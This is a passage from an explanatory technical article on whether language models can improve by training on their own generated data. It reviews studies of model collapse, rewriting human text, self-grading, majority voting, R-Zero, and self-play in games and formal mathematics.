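Each step multiplies the difference between the model and $P$ by $1-\alpha_t$. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the difference falls to 1% of its original size after 99 steps and continues toward zero. It levels off at half its original size if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The share of outside data can therefore shrink to zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. With finite samples, the amount of generated data must also grow fast enough that random errors don't overwhelm the shrinking correction.

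Outside data can correct a model's mistakes, but so can a proof checker, an experiment or the rules of chess, even if the model writes all of its own training data. Zenil and colleagues argue that open-ended improvement also needs what they call symbolic model synthesis, which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing their consequences. The testing is essential because a program written by the model can be wrong, like any of its other output.

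This requirement is weaker than its name suggests. Zenil and colleagues define it by what a system does, so a neural network that builds and tests programs meets it. They say leading developers already use such methods in systems like Fable and Astra. They therefore conclude that language models can't improve themselves by imitating their own output alone, but don't rule out self-improvement by other methods.

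They also limit the drift result to repeated random sampling, not the training of neural networks in general, and reject any universal law that synthetic data must cause collapse. They accept that more computation can uncover consequences of information a system already has. For example, a model could work through a long calculation and then train to give the answer immediately. The argument that the best successor is a copy would not apply to its quick answers, because the model would be imitating a slower and more accurate version of itself.

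### What collapse requires

In simple models such as the bell curve, sampling error alone causes complete collapse only if the loop keeps discarding its old data, draws too few new samples to make up for the loss, and gets no effective correction from outside. These conditions rarely hold together in the training of large models. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* notes that nobody deletes the web's existing content en masse when new synthetic text appears. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 to 2 to 15 trillion tokens over three successive generations of Meta's Llama models, according to Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues. Developers can also keep data collected before synthetic text became common. Keeping old data is not a complete safeguard, though. If each new batch has too little variety, even a bell curve fitted to all the accumulated data eventually collapses, and *When Models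 Don't Collapse* constructs cases in which maximum likelihood can fail on accumulated data.

Milder damage can occur under much weaker conditions. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites research by Pew that found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages put online after ChatGPT came out. Developers can't reliably separate this text from human writing, and some of it has a bias towards common phrasing that accumulation dilutes but doesn't remove. People choose what to publish, so this text isn't quite unselected output, but they may not choose it for accuracy or variety. Models trained on it are most likely to lose rare facts and unusual styles, and average benchmark scores may not reveal these losses.

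Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own answers is closer to the dangerous case if developers don't mix in older data. Some methods let the model filter these answers by its own confidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can help under its assumptions. The model then no longer trains on everything it writes, although its judgement may drift along with its output.

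Keeping all the old data would do little to help a loop that starts from nothing. Accumulation preserves what is in the first batch, which is mostly noise if it comes from a network with random weights. Preserving the first batch is valuable when it is human text, and methods that rewrite human documents can benefit from this.

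## What can a model gain by rewriting and extending human text?

A model can paraphrase each human-written document, connect its parts or spell out its reasoning, and a new model can train on the result. This often helps, but the source of the gain depends on which model wrote the text. In distillation, a stronger model writes it, and the student may pick up what that model learned from its own, much larger training set. In bootstrapping, the generator has learned only from data available to the student, so any gain comes from better use of the same data.

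Human text can be put to better use because language models learn slowly from it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, while leading open models train on 15 trillion. A model may need to see a fact worded in hundreds or thousands of ways before learning it. It may also learn "A is B" without being able to work out "B is A".

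### Connecting the parts of a small corpus

Their method, EntiGraph, teaches an existing model the contents of a few documents:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair and each group of three, it writes a passage about how they relate in that document.
3. The student trains on these passages, mixed with some ordinary web text to limit forgetting.

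A document with 20 entities gives 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the list itself forces the output to vary.

The corpus was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 expanded it into 455 million tokens, and Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, trained on the expanded text. The test had 4,609 four-choice questions about the books.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
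| Llama 3 8B, from memory | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph, from memory | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with a search tool for the books | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph, with the search tool | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, from memory | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 with the right book in its input | 86.1% |

Training on the books themselves made the student model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly with the amount of text, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

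GPT-4 was far stronger than the student. Its memory of the books can't explain the whole gain, because the student ended up remembering them better than GPT-4 did, but its skill at reading might. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with a generator about as capable as the student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text, but each doubling of the amount of text raised it by the same amount. With 334 million tokens, the student still beat GPT-4's score from memory, so most of the gain, at least 12 of the original 17 points, didn't require a stronger teacher.

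Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which books state some links between entities, and a student trained on the books memorises only those links. If one chapter links Ann to Bob and another links Bob to Carol, the student doesn't learn how Ann relates to Carol. The generator picks two entities, follows the stated links from one to the other, and writes down how they are related.

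Suppose there are $V$ entities and the books state each possible link with probability $\lambda/V$, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1. With a large $V$ and unlimited writing, the share of links that the student learns approaches

$$(1-\rho)^2,\qquad\text{where }\rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

and $\rho$ is the chance that the chains of links leading from a random entity soon die out. With 1,000 entities and $\lambda=2$, the books state 0.2% of all links. Here $\rho$ is about 0.20, so the student eventually learns about 63%. No chain of stated links supports the other 37%, and they never appear, however much the generator writes.

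The model predicts that accuracy will rise quickly, then grow with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally level off. Accuracy with EntiGraph had not levelled off at 455 million tokens. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) went up to 700 million tokens on the same books, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both generator and student, and found that existing methods did level off. Question-and-answer pairs taught the student much more per token than synthetic documents did. Using a generator with 70 billion weights to write these pairs improved the result by only 0.1%.

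### Learning to write one document from another

Ordinary pre-training treats every document as independent of the rest. But a research paper and the code that implements it have a common subject, as do a novel and its film script. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, use these relations to make new text without an outside writer:

1. Pre-train a model on the corpus and find pairs of documents with similar content.
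2. Train the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the corpus and let it write new ones.
4. Train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

In symbols, the generator has to learn

$$P(d_2\mid d_1)=\sum_c P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two documents and $c$ is the concept behind both. To predict the second document well, it has to infer the concept from the first.

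The experiments used models with 3 billion weights, at two scales. The baseline repeated the real text 20 times. An "oracle" showed how well fresh human text would have worked with the same total amount of training.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Total training tokens, with repeats | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
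| Accuracy with repeated real text | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Accuracy with synthetic text added | 49.98% | 56.19% |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 53.20% | 57.08% |

The accuracies are averages over six sets of questions. Synthetic text produced 42% of the oracle's accuracy gain in the smaller run and 48% in the larger one. It helped compression less at the larger scale. In the smaller run, perplexity on held-out web text fell by 0.53, about half of the oracle's improvement, but in the larger run it fell by only 0.02, a sixth of the oracle's. With only two scales, it's hard to tell whether this is a trend.

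This is close to pure bootstrapping, because the generator and the student learned from the same corpus. Yang notes that self-improvement would be trivial if distillation were allowed. The method still relied on a small ready-made model, Qwen3-0.6B-Embedding, to identify similar documents. This comparison is coarse, and the researchers think the main model's own internal states could replace the embedding model.

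The synthetic documents did not always preserve the facts. In one source post about San Diego coffee houses, the writer complained that the baristas at Café Lestat couldn't make a good espresso, but a synthetic article based on it called them amazing. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smaller run and 8.7% of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The new models improved anyway, perhaps because they could still learn the facts from the real text.

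### Writing out the reasoning behind a text

A published proof or article leaves out much of the thinking that produced it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had a generator model reconstruct that thinking. They cut each document into passages of about eight sentences, and the generator wrote the missing background and reasoning for each one. A student model then trained on these "thoughts" and the original text together. Sometimes the thought came first, which taught the student to use reasoning to predict text, and sometimes the passage came first, which taught it to infer the reasoning.

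The first experiment was distillation. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts explaining passages from a corpus of mathematical web pages, which was 480 million tokens long. The student was TinyLlama, a much weaker model with 1.1 billion weights. After training on 8 billion tokens of pages and thoughts, including repeats, it solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. It solved 5.7% when trained on repeats of the original pages, and 11.2% when trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh pages. Training on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, which included reasoning steps, raised the score only to 19.4%, so the gain came partly from keeping the thoughts separate and attached to the passages they explained.

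The second experiment came much closer to bootstrapping. TinyLlama first learned the format from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts on a separate 240 million tokens. It then wrote its own for a fixed corpus of 1.92 billion tokens, about 4.6 billion tokens of thoughts per round. For each passage $X$ it wrote four candidate thoughts, and the procedure picked one at random with probability proportional to

$$w=\frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}.$$

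Here $p(Z)$ is how plausible the thought $Z$ is before seeing the passage, $p(X\mid Z)$ is how well it predicts the passage, and $q(Z\mid X)$ is how likely the model is to write it after seeing the passage. If two thoughts are equally plausible beforehand, but the passage is four times as likely after the second and the model is half as likely to write the second, then the second gets eight times the weight. A thought that merely copied the passage would predict it perfectly but would be implausible beforehand, so copying gains little.

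A new copy of TinyLlama then trained on the corpus with the chosen thoughts and generated the thoughts for the next round. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and levelled off in the fourth. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on similar problems before testing it, scores were still rising in the fourth round. The models scored higher than TinyLlama trained on the corpus without thoughts, whether it had the same number of passes over the text or the same total amount of training. Choosing among more candidate thoughts also improved results, up to the maximum of eight tested.

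In a variant that used new pages in every round, models did better when the latest model wrote the thoughts than when an earlier model kept writing them. This is direct evidence that a better learner can produce better data for the next round. But the gains were narrow. Without fine-tuning, scores on the simpler word problems of GSM8K fell from round to round, though they stayed above the baselines. More training on mathematics also tended to make the models worse at predicting ordinary web text.

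### How many times can one document be rewritten?

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how long additional rewrites of the same text keep improving a model. They trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens from 164,000 web pages, along with rewrites of those pages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, producing up to roughly 3.7 billion synthetic tokens. They estimated that the rewrites improved prediction of ordinary web pages as much as 48% more real text would have. The gain had nearly levelled off at 32 rewrites per page.

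Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, or "megadoc", with the original at the end raised the gain to 1.64 times. A second type of megadoc, which keeps the page in order but inserts reasoning at 32 points, raised it to 1.80 times. Megadocs let the model train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first, possibly because recovering a page from its rewrites is harder than rewriting it.

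The generator was again far stronger than the student. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think distillation isn't the whole explanation. Students five times larger gained more from the same synthetic text, even though they were closer to the generator in ability. They also cite a study in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved its recall of facts by training on its own paraphrases. The first argument is suggestive, but the larger students, trained on 200 million tokens, were still much weaker than a model trained on trillions.

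Yu and Xiong tested the point more directly. Their main generators began as an outside model, but in one test they used their own 400-million-parameter model, which they had taught to follow instructions using an existing set of examples. The benefit was nearly as large as with the outside generator. The instruction examples and the judge of faithfulness still came from elsewhere.

### Rephrasing the web

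In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, each on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages alone were no better than web text. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, and high shares hurt larger models more.

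The web text in that comparison was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad writing. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* by comparing rephrased text with DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection. They generated over a trillion tokens and trained models on equal parts synthetic and original text. Changing the form of the content helped more than improving the prose. Training on DCLM gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 benchmarks. Of eight existing ways to rephrase a page, only question-and-answer pairs clearly beat that, with 14.58, while rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14. Turning pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions did best, at 15.31, and tables, tutorials and lists of frequently asked questions also beat DCLM.

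The generator didn't have to be large. For a student with 6.2 billion weights, the average was 14.39 with a generator of 270 million weights, 16.85 with 1 billion and 16.69 with 27 billion. If students were mainly learning the generator's knowledge, the largest generator should have helped most. The result suggests that rephrasing is a fairly simple skill, so a model could do it for a larger successor. But the generators were Google's Gemma models, which were trained on far more text than the students' 21 billion tokens, so even the small ones were not necessarily weak.

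Returns from adding more synthetic text eventually fall. Microsoft's *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes a system that combines concepts from several documents into new mathematical text. The gains from this text faded near 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion weights reached peak performance at 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needed 4 trillion.

Developers already train models on large amounts of synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web pages. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. NVIDIA describes a pipeline that can produce 2 trillion. Rephrasing is therefore practical at the scale of modern pre-training, but these figures don't measure how much it contributes to a finished model's ability. According to Kang and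 colleagues, the developers of Microsoft's Phi models say that synthetic textbooks improve the models' reasoning but concede that such text can be weak on facts.

### Why the source matters

A model that rewrites a document has its rare facts in context every time, whereas without a source it can only imitate its own distribution, and repeated training on that output risks model collapse. While rewriting, the model can also do work that the student model's ordinary training would skip, such as connecting distant passages or trying several explanations of a step.

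Kang and colleagues' experiments are a fairly clean test because the same generator, Mistral 7B, both rephrased whole web pages and wrote textbook chapters from little more than keywords taken from such pages. Training on the rephrased pages alone gave about the same loss as training on web text, while training on the textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. Only the mixtures with textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. But a mixture with one-third textbooks outperformed plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, so loosely grounded text can still be useful in moderation.

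Kim and colleagues also tried text generated without a source document by a model trained on the same 200 million tokens as the student. This text improved a single student. But averaging the predictions of many students trained with it led to about the same final loss as averaging those of many students trained without it, so the text added no benefit beyond that of averaging. Rewrites and megadocs did lower that final loss, but Llama wrote them, so the comparison changes both which model generated the text and whether it worked from a document.

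Because of the data processing inequality, rewriting still can't supply a fact that is in neither the corpus nor the generator. If a corpus contains an inventor's letters but no clue to the inventor's date of birth, the generator can give the correct date only if it learned it elsewhere or guesses it. If it learned the date elsewhere, the student gets the fact by distillation. The student can't tell a learned date from a guess, and a wrong date may be worded as confidently in the synthetic text as a right one.

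## Can a model improve by grading its own work?

A model that rewrites human text adds mistakes that its student can't recognise, but the model might catch some of them by checking its output. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while completing one may take an hour. If judging is generally easier than producing, a model could write many answers, keep the ones it judges best and train on those. It would need no outside help, and it would no longer train on everything it writes, a practice that can lead to model collapse.

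### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain this way. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of the answers that model $f$ writes, and let $f_g$ stand for the answers that remain after a judge $g$ has filtered them. The generation–verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

When a model grades its own work, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time and, when grading, keeps 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 30 right and 15 wrong. So 67% of the answers it trains on are right, a gap of 27 points over the original 40%. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

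Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models and had each model judge its own. With nearly every judging method, the smallest models had no positive gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models had positive gaps, and with some methods the gap, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pre-training computation. Every model judged leniently, giving 10 more often than any other score when it rated its answers from 1 to 10. The largest Qwen-2 model had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with three methods used separately, and a gap of 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

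The gap also depends on the task, as the results for three Qwen-2 models show:

| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model gains almost nothing from grading its own trivia answers, because judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Even when a solution is easier to check than to find, a particular model may still be unable to check it. With sudoku, for example, only the largest models could check their own grids well enough to benefit.

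When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on GSM8K, the gap shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Some of the early improvement was superficial. In the first round, two models gained more than their gap allowed because training had taught them to put answers in the required format.

### Sharpening

The data processing inequality says that a model can't gain information about the world by processing its own output, so the improvement needs another explanation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that training makes knowledge the model already has easier to use. They call this sharpening. A self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$ scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ using only the original model, and the sharpened model gives the answer with the highest score:

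$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x).$$

The simplest self-reward is the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer. A model can calculate this quickly for any given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Picking the most likely token at each step doesn't reliably find it, because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely answers. Sharpening does the search during training, so the finished model can give that answer immediately.

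The search, like any selection from a model's own samples, can find an answer only if the model sometimes writes it. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the best answer. Deliberate exploration can reduce this number, but only for models with a helpful mathematical structure.

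In one set of experiments, models generated 50 answers to each question and were trained on the one to which they assigned the highest probability. Relative to its starting value, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on the competition problems in MATH, 12% on a test of logical deduction and 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Probability is also an imperfect guide to quality, since it favours short answers. On GSM8K, one model did worse when it chose among more candidates, because the short ones left out useful reasoning.

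### Voting, and when the majority is wrong

When a question has a definite answer, a model can also answer it several times, treat the most common final answer as correct, and train to give that answer.

Suppose a model is right on 40% of single tries, and its wrong answers are so scattered that no two agree. In a vote among ten tries, the right answer wins whenever at least two tries reach it, which has a probability of

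$$1-0.6^{10}-10\cdot0.4\cdot0.6^{9}\approx 95\%.$$

Breaking ties at random brings the vote's accuracy to 96%. If training makes a single try as accurate as the vote was, single-try accuracy rises from 40% to 96% with no outside help.

Now suppose that on other questions the model is also right 40% of the time, but all its wrong tries contain the same slip and give the same answer. The vote is then right only 27% of the time with ten tries, and about 2% with a hundred. Training on it teaches the model to make the slip more often. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, repeated training gives these accuracies:

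| Round | Scattered errors | Shared error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 96% | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 100% | 6% | 53% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average rises and then falls under the same training rule because training corrects scattered errors almost at once but takes longer to entrench shared ones. By the third round every vote is unanimous, so the model can learn nothing more from voting, and on half the questions it has lost the right answers it used to give.

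### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop in which a model writes the questions as well as the answers. It starts with two copies of one pre-trained model, a Challenger and a Solver, and each round works as follows:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger earns the most when half of the answers agree with the most common one, and loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.
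2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each ten times.
3. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven answers agree with the most common one, and uses that answer as the label.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the Solver for matching the labels.

After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, rose from 42.6% to 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average reached 45.0% with questions from an untrained Challenger, so adapting the questions to the Solver accounted for much of the gain. The average on three tests of general reasoning also rose, from 26.3% to 31.2%.

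The labels became less reliable as training went on. Judged against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 79% of them were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Another comparison in the same paper found lower figures, and also tested a version in which one model played both roles:

| Round | Labels right, two models | Mathematics score | Labels right, one model | Mathematics score |
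|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 32.6% | 45.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |

Part of the decline came from harder questions. The first-round Solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but 47% of the third round's. The Solver was still improving, since its third-round version did better on the newest questions than the base model did. But the labels were worst on the questions meant to challenge it. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports a similar decline, using answers that people had checked. In a loop where the model explored freely, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

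The questions also got worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds. Its mathematics score started at 46.2% in their tests, peaked at 49.1% in the third round and ended at 34.6%. They had a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, examine samples of the questions. In the first round, 76.5% were valid, meaning they made sense and had a definite answer. By the fifth round, only 39.5% were valid, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's filter were.

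The filter favoured the bad questions it was meant to remove, because it keeps questions on which the Solver's answers partly disagree. Answers disagree when a problem is hard, but also when it is ambiguous or contradictory. A reward for difficulty similarly favours noise. The Challenger also learned to repeat itself. The five most common problem types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. The repetition penalty missed this because it compared wording, which split the largest type into 22 groups.

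To test whether invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and then on the same set with those 507 repaired. The model scored 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with the repaired one. They then built a version of the loop, R-Quest, in which the Solver rejects invalid questions and a frozen copy of the base model looks for repeated ones. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round.

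R-Quest shows that the collapse isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that a model can prevent it alone. The Solver first learned to spot invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. GPT-5.6 Sol took no further part once the loop had started, but the Solver kept training on a small share of those examples in every round.

### A loop without an independent signal

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* gives a general reason to expect a limit. Let $X$ be whatever determines which answers are right, and let $Z_t$ be the model after round $t$. If the model writes the next round's data and nothing else enters, the data processing inequality gives

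$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t).$$

Now add an outside signal $S$, such as the verdicts of a proof checker. The limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

The last term is the information the signal adds to what the model already contains. It is zero if the signal depends only on the model, as a vote among the model's own answers does.

The paper describes collapse as the predicted outcome of a loop without such a signal. That claim is stronger than the inequality supports, because the inequality rules out a systematic gain in information, not a gain in accuracy. In the example with scattered errors, the original model's probabilities already favoured the right answer, so training on the vote added no information, yet accuracy more than doubled. But once the model reliably gives the answers its own probabilities favour, further voting won't raise accuracy any further.

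A grader that learns from its own verdicts can also change its standards. The same paper describes a judge model trained to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise. One version had to infer the requirements from the conversation. The researchers repeatedly retrained it on its own previous output, and it accepted fewer answers in every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers stayed the same. Its criticisms looked plausible in each round, so nothing inside the loop revealed the drift. The paper gives no figures and describes the work as ongoing, so it shows that this drift can happen, but not how often.

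Inconsistency alone is less harmful. When another of their judges scored 1,000 answers 16 times each, its verdicts on every requirement matched all 16 times for only 24% of the answers. Models trained with this judge still improved on unfamiliar tasks, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Errors in the same direction add up, which happens when most of a model's attempts contain the same mistake.

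The paper therefore recommends a judge that doesn't change along with the model. But in R-Quest, a frozen judge led to a lower mathematics score over five rounds (49.9%) than a Solver that kept learning to recognise invalid questions (51.6%). The examples from the stronger model may have kept the learning judge from drifting.

### When do further updates stop teaching anything?

If the gains run out, it would be useful to know when. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then compare its average loss $\ell$ on the next round's data $D_t$ with its loss on the data it was trained on:

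$$C_t=\ell(D_t)-\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the new data contain patterns that the old data lacked, the small model predicts them poorly and $C_t$ is positive. With a perfect fit, the measure equals

$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_t\,\|\,D_{t-1})+H(D_t)-H(D_{t-1}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of each round's data.

The two parts of the formula can cancel, so a value of zero does not necessarily mean that the new round adds nothing, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose one round produces the letters A, B, C and D equally often, and the next produces them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The KL divergence is 0.25 bits and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.75, so $C_t$ is exactly zero even though the data have become less varied. Meaningless text would also raise $C_t$, because the small model couldn't predict it, so $C_t$ does not reliably measure what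 is "learnable".

$C_t$ was still a useful warning in practice. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested the model on 500 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each. $C_t$ reached zero in the third round, and accuracy peaked in the fourth.

| Round | Right on a single try | Right at least once in eight tries | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
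| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

In runs of six self-training methods, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for continuing to the end. This was within one percentage point of the accuracy at the best stopping time, and the rule needed no test questions with known answers.

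The number of different correct solutions had already started to fall when accuracy peaked. Song and colleagues saw the same trade-off earlier in the process. As their models improved over repeated rounds, they became more likely to solve a problem within a few tries, but less likely to solve it at least once in a large number of tries. This is probably because models reject unusual answers when grading their own work, even when those answers are right. The trade-off can be acceptable in a product, since users normally see one answer. It is worse for a loop that has to keep improving, because a model can select only from the answers it still writes, and later rounds may need answers that are now rare.

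Outside data can restart progress at that point. Wang and colleagues used their measure to control training and reached an average of 53.6% on the seven mathematics benchmarks before the loop stopped. They then added outside problems, favoring ones similar to those the model had failed, and the average rose to 55.7%.

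## How far does self-play go when answers can be checked?

The rules of chess determine who won, so a chess program doesn't have to grade its own games. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, is the clearest success of learning from self-generated data. It started with random weights and no human games and became stronger than the best earlier programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

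### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores hundreds of continuations. It begins with moves the network favours and shifts towards those that lead to positions with a high $v$. The share of the search spent on move $a$ becomes a new probability, $\pi_a$.
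2. **Play.** The program picks its moves using these new probabilities, playing both sides until the game ends with a result $z$.
3. **Training.** The network's weights change to reduce

$$(z-v)^2+\sum_a \pi_a\log\frac{1}{p_a},$$

plus a small penalty on large weights.

The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second trains it to predict the search's choice of move, using the same kind of loss that language models minimise when they predict the next token. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search tries it in 480 of its 800 continuations because it keeps turning out well. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

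The rules of a game such as chess specify the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and who wins. Playing against itself also gives the program an opponent of its own strength at every stage. Because generating games this way needs only computation, AlphaZero could play 44 million training games of chess in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

The same method worked for all three games, but each needed its own network, trained from scratch. The chess network trained only on chess positions and couldn't play Go. Applying the method elsewhere requires another set of rules for simulating every action and scoring every result.

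### Starting from axioms

Mathematics has such rules for proofs, since software can check every step. But as Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, point out, the axioms don't determine which statement to prove. Their system, Minimo, therefore has to find its own problems. It starts with a randomly initialised transformer and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Each round has three steps:

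1. The model writes 200 conjectures. Software rules out any token that would make a statement ill-formed, so even an untrained model writes meaningful ones.
2. A tree search guided by the model tries to prove each conjecture.
3. The model trains on the proofs, and on how hard each statement was to prove, so that it can aim for harder ones next time.

At first, Minimo's search proved only 10% to 20% of the conjectures. But a failed search often proves something else. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may establish that 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo treats that result as though it had been the goal. These accidental theorems gave the model hundreds of extra examples. Without them, the model drifted towards easy conjectures.

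Over five rounds, the longest proof Minimo found for one of its own conjectures grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic, and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also proved a growing share of 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of a teaching game about natural numbers, none of which were in its training data. Because the model had never seen human text, it must have learned these skills from the axioms, the search and its own practice.

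But the gains shrank in the last rounds, and the conjectures grew longer but not deeper. The hardest one in group theory was that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, where $e$ is the element that leaves others unchanged when multiplied by them. Its proof took nine steps, but the result doesn't interest mathematicians. Minimo also couldn't reuse its theorems, so it had to start every proof from the axioms. Proofs without intermediate results can be exponentially longer.

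*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent without this restriction. It also starts with only axioms and rules of inference, but it picks out useful theorems and reuses them in later proofs. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some problems written by people. Its theorems also helped a language model write proofs.

### A conjecturer and a prover

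*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) began with a language model that could already write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. The goal was to prove as many as possible of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection based on ordinary mathematics problems. In the usual method, expert iteration, a model attempts every statement and trains on the proofs that pass the check, but progress stalls once only hard statements are left. In one of the paper's tests, which used a different proof language, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements succeeded, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

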